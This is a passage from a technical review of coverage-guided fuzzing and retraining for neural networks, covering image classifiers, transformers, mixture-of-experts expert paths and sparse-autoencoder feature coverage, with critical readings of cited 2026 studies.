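The drop could come from losing the descriptions, the predicted class or both. Removing only the class would settle this. The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' finding that dissimilar sentences are associated with wrong answers, since a wrong answer usually changes the sentence.

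Because NSGen rewards a change of answer, its high count is not good evidence that following new paths through the network finds more faults. Rewarding such changes is fine if the aim is to find failures. Boundary pressure also uses the network's output, and it did well in the comparison with random choice.

NSGen partly meets the objection about balance. On ImageNet, its failures covered 51 more classes than NLC's on average. With ResNet50, however, they covered only one more class than those of plain boundary coverage (751 versus 750). On CIFAR-10, where all but one of the criteria in the full campaign reached every class, NSGen's failures were less evenly spread than those of neuron coverage.

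### Retraining on the inputs a fuzzer finds

Testers also hope to repair a network by training it on its failures. Vekariya and colleagues tried this in 2026 with their four image datasets. They retrained each network on the failing images from campaigns guided by one criterion, then tested it on failing images from campaigns guided by other criteria. The table gives the average accuracy on these held-out images:

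| Images | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.7% | 89.4% | 86.8 |
| House numbers | 7.1% | 68.6% | 61.5 |
| Traffic signs | 1.1% | 77.9% | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 85.4% | 85.1 |

The average gain was 77.53 points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by an average of only 0.37 points. The choice of coverage criterion made little difference to either result. All the campaigns were guided, though, so unguided fuzzing might have done as well.

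The gain looks larger than it is because the held-out set contains only images that the original network got wrong, which puts the starting accuracy close to zero. A second network, trained on the same original data from different starting weights, would probably classify some of these images correctly without being trained on fuzzed images. If it got 40% right, only about half of the 77.53 points would be due to the fuzzed images. Vekariya and colleagues don't report this control.

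In principle, the starting accuracy should be zero. The 7.1% for house numbers suggests that some failures didn't recur when the network ran on the images again, perhaps because saving the images rounded their pixel values.

The training and held-out images are also closely related. Every campaign used the same test photographs and the same mutations, such as fog, rain and blur. The network could train on a foggy version of a stop sign photograph and then be tested on a blurred version of the same photograph. The gain is decent evidence that retraining helps with these kinds of change, which is valuable if they will occur in use. It is much weaker evidence that retraining helps with new photographs or with changes the fuzzer never made.

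### Accuracy on the original images

The original test set isn't a fully independent check either, because the fuzzer used its correctly classified images as seeds. Retraining on altered copies of those images, with their correct labels, may have helped the network keep getting them right, so the average loss of 0.37 points may understate the true loss. This reuse of test images can't explain why accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by more than three points, because that gain must come from images the network had previously got wrong, and those were never seeds. Some of the benefit may come from the extra training itself.

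The average also hides a serious loss on traffic signs. Vekariya and colleagues report a loss of about 2.0 to 3.1 points there, depending on the criterion, although elsewhere they give 2.35 points as the largest loss on any dataset. The original network misclassified only 38 of 12,631 signs, and a loss of 2.0 points raises that to about 290. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the network will be used in fog or on blurred images.

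Seed selection mattered far more than the coverage criterion. On CIFAR-100, retraining on failures found with Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on fuzzed images by 84.05 points, compared with 77.40 for DeepHunter's rule and 23.95 for the simplified TensorFuzz rule. With the TensorFuzz rule, accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 images also fell by 42.77 points, and the average drop across the four datasets was 21.05 points. That rule draws its failures from very few seeds, so the network probably learned those images and got worse at the rest. Vekariya and colleagues appear to have retrained on the failing images alone, so mixing in the original training data might have prevented much of the drop.

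### Retraining against a different kind of change

Huang and colleagues used a cleaner test. They split each test set in half, made 1,000 failing images from the first half and added them to the training data. They then tested the retrained network on the second half, using both unaltered images and images altered by two attacks, PGD and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM). The added images and the test images therefore came from different photographs, and the attacks differed from the fuzzer's mutations.

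Over all twelve pairings, accuracy rose by 1.76 points on unaltered images, 8.55 on PGD images and 20.45 on BIM images. Nearly all of the improvement came from the flower photographs:

| Test images | Average change, flowers | Average change, other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | +7.4 points | −0.1 points |
| PGD | +33.5 points | +0.2 points |
| BIM | +65.5 points | +5.4 points |

The flower dataset has only 1,020 training images, so adding 1,000 more almost doubled it. The new images were also made from photographs that the network hadn't trained on. Adding those photographs unaltered might have produced much of the gain, and this would have been simple to check. On the other datasets, robustness to BIM improved modestly, but accuracy against PGD stayed below 3%. Huang and colleagues didn't retrain with images from the other criteria or from unguided mutation, so the experiment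 can't show how much their guidance helped beyond supplying extra altered images.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2022, in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* They retrained a network that detects people in crowded scenes, using failing images chosen with and without a requirement that they raise coverage. Retraining made the network more robust, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped. The small differences between criteria in the 2026 experiments are consistent with this result but don't confirm it.

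A tester who wants to know whether coverage helps a particular network can retrain four copies for the same length of time:

- one on the original training data only;
- one with randomly mutated images added, whether or not they fail;
- one with failures from an unguided fuzzer added;
- one with the same number of failures from a guided fuzzer added.

All the added images should come from the same pool of training photographs, and the two sets of failures should draw on similar numbers of seeds. The test images should come from photographs that no fuzzer used and include at least one kind of change absent from retraining. The difference between the last two copies measures what coverage guidance contributes, and repeating the training a few times shows whether that difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

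## Applying the method to transformers and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input quite differently. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. It scores how relevant the other tokens are to a given one and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A feed-forward network, like the ones in earlier sections, then processes each token's list separately. The last layer gives either a class for the whole text or a probability for every possible next token.

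### What changes for the tester

A fuzzer can raise a pixel from 120 to 121, but it can't change a word in such small steps. The midpoint between the embeddings of "good" and "great", for example, doesn't correspond to any token. Gradient search can still calculate a useful direction, but the tester then has to replace the result with a real token, which may undo the effect. Rounding to pixel levels causes the same problem, but with much smaller steps. Even a one-letter typo can be a large change, because the model may split an unfamiliar spelling into several tokens.

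The number of activations is another difficulty. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested the usual coverage criteria on transformers, counts the outputs of both the attention step and the feed-forward network as neurons. By that definition, the standard version of BERT, an early transformer, has about 64,500 neurons, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters has about 745,000. Each neuron also produces a separate value for every token, so a text of 128 tokens gives about 95 million values in the Llama model. At four bytes each, these values take up 380 megabytes, and those for 10,000 such texts would fill nearly four terabytes.

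Ren and colleagues reduce this by averaging each neuron's output over the tokens, which also makes texts of different lengths comparable. But an average can hide a brief, strong response. If a neuron outputs 6 for one token in a sentence of 20 and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.3, so it would count as off at a threshold of 0.5. Taking the maximum instead would keep the 6, but long texts would tend to score higher just because they have more tokens.

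### Mutating text without changing the correct answer

TensorFuzz changed one character at a time in its language-model experiment. Ren and colleagues' fuzzer works mainly with words, replacing them with synonyms, changing the tense or repeating part of the text. They decided against swapping words because "I saw a man with a telescope" and "I saw a telescope with a man" mean different things.

The remaining mutations can also change the correct answer. One of the tasks is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" do, but changing the first to "How did I learn to swim?" gives them different meanings, so a fuzzer that checks against the old answer records a false failure. Such a change of tense would rarely matter when the task is to identify the topic of a news article.

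Limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure that a mutated text keeps its meaning, since one word can reverse a sentence. Choosing the mutations for each task is safer. People can usually check a sample of the failures more quickly with short texts than with images.

### Whether coverage responds to errors in text

Ren and colleagues list six models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and Llama. They used four classification tasks (news topics, film reviews, question pairs, and whether one sentence follows from another), along with translation and summarisation. The criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, two versions of NLC and causality-aware coverage. They left out DeepPath's chains because there are too many of them, sign-sign coverage because it takes too much computation, and SNPC and ANPC because relevance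 propagation is often impractical in testing. The study therefore provides little evidence about following a particular path, although causality-aware coverage does take connections between layers into account.

Their first experiment includes a control for noise, which earlier studies of adversarial examples often lacked. They began with 5,000 correctly classified texts and made two altered sets of the same size. Small changes to characters or words left the model's answer unchanged in the noisy set, while similar changes made it wrong in the faulty set.

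Both sets raised coverage by almost the same amount. Across 33 combinations of criterion setting and model type, the changes that Ren and colleagues list average about 4.6 percentage points for the noisy set and 4.8 for the faulty one. They report the difference as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in another passage, while the averages of the listed changes differ by 0.23 points. By any of these figures, nearly all the extra coverage came from altering the texts rather than from the errors.

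Some differences were larger than the average. In the models that generate text one token at a time, such as Llama, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points for the faulty set and 1.9 for the noisy one. Repeated subsampling also showed a statistically significant difference for all three types of model under four of the eleven settings. So coverage contains a little information about errors, but a fuzzer would keep harmless changes almost as readily as harmful ones. Even this small difference could be due to the size of the changes, if those that made the model fail were slightly bigger than those that only added noise.

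### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage was better at distinguishing varied test sets from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two repetitive sets, one the same size and one larger, both made by slightly altering a small sample of the originals. A good criterion should rank the original set first, the larger repetitive set second and the smaller one last. On the classification tasks, the criteria produced this ranking in 26 of 33 cases, whereas a random ranking would be right about one time in six. Most failures came from NLC or from neuron coverage with a low threshold, which was close to 100% for every set.

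In the Llama model, k-multisection coverage with ten sections was 98.9% for the original texts and 92.2% for the smaller repetitive set, the opposite of the result for noisy copies of CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging over tokens is a likely reason, because replacing one word in 20 may leave the average mostly unchanged, while noise can change every pixel of an image.

They also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of classes, using 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Boundary coverage in the Llama model was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, so adding a second class raised coverage far more than adding texts from the same one. If the texts have labels, the tester can count the classes instead. Coverage is more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to pay people to label, as Ren and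 colleagues suggest.

### Guided and unguided fuzzing of text

For the fuzzing experiment, Ren and colleagues chose 1,000 test inputs as seeds and generated 10,000 mutated texts with each method. Like DeepHunter, their fuzzer measures coverage for each batch of mutants and leaves failures out of the queue.

In classification, a failure is a mutated text that changes the model's answer. For translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely the output's wording matches a reference text written in advance:

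| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 texts | Fall in BLEU | Time, classification | Time, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | 7.11% | Not given | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 7.56% | 97 seconds | 2,146 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 7.94% | 115 seconds | 2,990 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 | 7.61% | 157 seconds | 3,842 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% | 265 seconds | 7,702 seconds |

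According to the paper's abstract, guidance increased the number of failing inputs by 4.56%, but the introduction gives 3.35%. The results support the abstract's figure, since the failure rate was 20.45% with combined guidance and 15.89% with unguided mutation, a difference of 4.56 percentage points. None of the differences in the table is 3.35. In relative terms, combined guidance found about 29% more failures than unguided mutation.

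That figure applies only to the three criteria together. Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures in 10,000 texts, which could easily be due to chance. Boundary coverage added 226, a more convincing gain, though Ren and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

They say the combination succeeds because the three criteria capture complementary aspects of the model. But strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper half of the regions that boundary coverage counts. Any text that raises it should raise boundary coverage too, so it can't make the combination keep any extra texts. The jump from 1,815 to 2,045 failures must then come from adding neuron coverage, which did almost nothing by itself, or from variation between runs. Repeating the experiment with just neuron and boundary coverage would help settle this.

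The unguided run also appears to have mutated only the original texts, so part of the 4.56-point difference may come from building on earlier mutants. The comparison uses equal numbers of texts, with no time reported for the unguided run. At these failure rates, the combined guidance finds more failures in equal time only if it adds less than 29% to the time per text.

The BLEU results are weaker evidence of faults. If a mutation changes the input to the past tense, a correct translation will also be in the past tense and will match the old reference less closely. BLEU can therefore fall even when the model translates the new sentence correctly.

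The models were also small and old for 2026, dating from 2018 to 2023 and ranging from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues found similar results across most of this range, with the expected order of variety appearing in 8 of 11 cases for BERT, 9 of 11 for T5 and 9 of 11 for Llama. This is some reason to expect the same in somewhat larger models, but the largest are far outside the range. The mixture-of-experts design changes what a path is and, as Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, makes models with trillions of parameters practical.

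### Paths made of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks, called experts, in each layer. A small component called a router gives each expert a probability for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢ × Fᵢ(x), added up over the selected experts

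where x is the token's list of numbers, pᵢ is the probability of expert i, and Fᵢ(x) is that expert's output. Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the router selects two. The output is then 0.5 × F₁(x) + 0.3 × F₂(x), and the other two experts do no work for this token.

Gu and colleagues define an expert path as the sequence of top-ranked experts for a token, one per layer. A tester can record this short list without picking a threshold for thousands of neurons. Each token has its own path, so a 20-token sentence has 20 paths.

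However, counting only the top-ranked expert can be misleading. Suppose the router selects two experts and their probabilities change from 0.41 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.41. This counts as a new path, even though the same two experts are used with almost the same weights. If the second and third experts swap ranks instead, the router selects a different expert and the output can jump, but the path counts as unchanged. A ReLU switching on causes no such jump. A tester looking for changes in behaviour should therefore record the whole set of selected experts in each layer.

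### How many expert paths a model uses

With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, there are 16²⁴ possible paths, or about 10²⁹. Gu and colleagues report that tokens cluster into a small fraction of these. Some frequent paths mostly handle punctuation, while others handle people's names, verbs of speaking or expressions of time. This pattern emerged from training the model to predict text, without being specified in advance.

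The clustering is less striking when compared with the number of tokens. Gu and colleagues ran about 7 million tokens through a model, and 7 million tokens can't use more than 7 million paths. They measured how evenly the tokens spread with routing entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) × log₂ P(e), added up over all paths e

P(e) is the share of tokens that take path e. If the tokens spread evenly over eight paths, the entropy H is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The model's entropy was 22.20 bits, which corresponds to about 4.8 million equally common paths. If every token had its own path, the entropy would be about 22.7 bits. Assuming the entropy was calculated directly from the observed shares, only one or two tokens took a typical path.

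A fuzzer that kept every text with a new expert path would keep nearly all of them. Favouring rare paths would help little, because most paths occur only once or twice. Counting single experts has the opposite problem. This model has only 384, and training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens fairly evenly between them, so a modest set of varied texts would probably reach them all. Counting pairs of experts in neighbouring layers is a possible compromise. There are 23 × 16² = 5,888 such pairs, which is few enough to track but probably too many to cover quickly.

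Changing the model can also reduce the number of paths. When Gu and colleagues made each block of four neighbouring layers share one router, entropy fell to 21.14 bits, roughly halving the effective number of paths. The modified model averaged 49.6% accuracy on eight tasks, compared with 47.5% for the ordinary version.

In another experiment, they trained a model with shared routers for a short time, picked its most common paths and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, which is about the same as the 48.7% without a limit. A model can therefore learn to work with very few paths, which makes it doubtful that each of the millions of paths in an unrestricted model does something different. The experiment doesn't show how an unrestricted model behaves when an input takes a path it has seldom used.

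Rare combinations of experts are a plausible place to look for faults, because the experts have had little training on inputs that bring them together. But Gu and colleagues study routing to improve training and don't fuzz for rare paths, and none of the models that Ren and colleagues fuzzed has experts, so neither study shows whether rare expert paths contain more errors. A simple first test, before building a fuzzer, would be to sort existing test questions by how rare their expert pairs are and compare error rates. The comparison should match questions for difficulty and topic, since unusual questions may be harder and more likely to take rare paths.

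### Why an expert has no single topic

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that experts don't divide their work neatly by subject, such as medicine or law, so a tester can't assume that a medical question will exercise a medical expert. The study looked for the detailed features of a text that best predict whether the router will choose a given expert, took the top 20 for each expert and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups.

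If an expert had one topic, its 20 features would all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, both openly available models. Features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. An expert's features are more alike than randomly chosen ones, but they still cover many unrelated subjects. The figure of 16.6 is correct only if all 50 groups are the same size. If some are much larger than others, random choice would give fewer groups, and the experts would look even less specialised.

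Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unrelated subjects seldom appear together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. The penalty for uneven use may also matter, because when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread them over many experts to use all the experts evenly.

Reaching an expert once tests only a small part of what it does. A question about chemistry and a line of poetry might use the same expert for different purposes, but a fuzzer that only counts which experts have been reached would record no new coverage for the second input. For the same reason, failures that share an expert may not share a cause.

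### Features as units of coverage

The features that Lasy and colleagues used can themselves serve as units of coverage. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given token. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe, the calculation is

z = ReLU(xW), and x̂ = zWᵀ

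Here x is the activation list, z is the longer list, and x̂ is an approximation of x rebuilt from z. Training adjusts W so that x̂ stays close to x while z has few non-zero entries. Each entry of z is a feature. Many features respond to something people can recognise, while a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One feature in the study responded to talk of cheating in exams, and another responded only to the word "According".

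Li and colleagues define feature activation coverage as

FAC = (relevant features active in the data set) / (relevant features active in a large reference collection)

A feature counts as active if its value exceeds a threshold for at least one token. A language model identifies the features relevant to the task from short descriptions of them. If the reference collection activates 500 relevant features and the tester's data activates 350 of those, coverage is 70% and the other 150 are missing features. The tester can read the descriptions of these missing features, as with NSGen's neurons.

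This criterion also can't detect that something is missing if the autoencoder never learned a feature for it or the reference collection never activates that feature. The features come from a single layer, so they don't trace a path through the model. Li and colleagues say that one layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which depends on several layers working together.

### Writing text to activate a missing feature

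To fill the gaps, Li and colleagues use a language model to write new texts in two steps:

1. From the description of a missing feature, the language model writes a few candidate texts. The autoencoder measures how strongly each one activates the feature, and the method picks a strong example and a weak one.
2. The language model sees both examples and writes more texts. The method keeps only those that activate the feature above the threshold.

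This method steers towards a chosen internal target. It needs no gradient through the text because the language model proposes whole passages and the method selects which to keep by their measured activation. In tests, showing the language model a strong and a weak example consistently activated more of the missing features than using the description alone.

Li and colleagues then trained models on the new texts. They compared the results with those of seven other ways of generating training text: Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, Magpie, CoT-Self-Instruct, SAO, Prismatic Synthesis and SynAlign. The table also includes training on a full human-annotated data set. Reward modelling means predicting which answer people prefer, and behaviour steering means strengthening or weakening a tendency by adjusting the model's activations:

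| Task | Baseline | Full human data set | Best of the seven | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 39.0 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling | 62.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Behaviour steering, first test | 16.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Behaviour steering, second test | −2.0 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Instruction following | 1.8 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

The scores use a different measure for each task, but higher is always better. Feature coverage scored highest on every task. Its lead is least certain in toxicity detection, where the results varied by about 4 points either way. In a separate comparison of model families, the same Llama model scored 49.1 on that task after training on feature-based texts, below SynAlign's 58.8. The two experiments presumably used different settings, so the size of the gain seems to depend a good deal on those settings.

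Across the training sets for toxicity detection, feature coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's score. Li and colleagues found better evidence that coverage itself helps when they fixed the number of new texts at 200 and varied the share of missing features those texts covered from 30% to 100%. The score rose with each increase in coverage, so the gain didn't come only from having more data.

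These results are about training, and Li and colleagues didn't count faults. A model may well have handled a text badly before learning something new from it, but a feature can also be missing from the data because the model already handles it well. Coverage guidance might therefore be more useful for improving a training set than for finding errors.

### Using features in a test

A tester could apply the same two steps to a test set, but must check that each new text activates its feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text written from a feature's description activates that feature, in two layers of each of three models. With the standard descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, the success rate was between 16% and 38%. The paper's own method, which trains a model to write descriptions that work, raised it to between 27% and 58%.

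Some features stay inactive partly because their descriptions are vague. Neuronpedia described one feature as relating to coding syntax and web development, but a text about web page layout didn't activate it at all. He et al. described the same feature as referring to the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart activated it strongly. Writing more texts helps when a description is roughly right, but if it names the wrong thing, the feature may stay inactive however many texts the language model writes. The tester should list such features as not reached instead of counting them as tested.

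The new texts also need correct answers. For toxicity detection, people can read each text and label it. For open-ended questions, the tester needs a checkable answer or a metamorphic relation. To find out whether targeting features helps, the tester can have the same language model write an equal number of texts for the same task without a target feature, then compare how many distinct, confirmed errors each set triggers.
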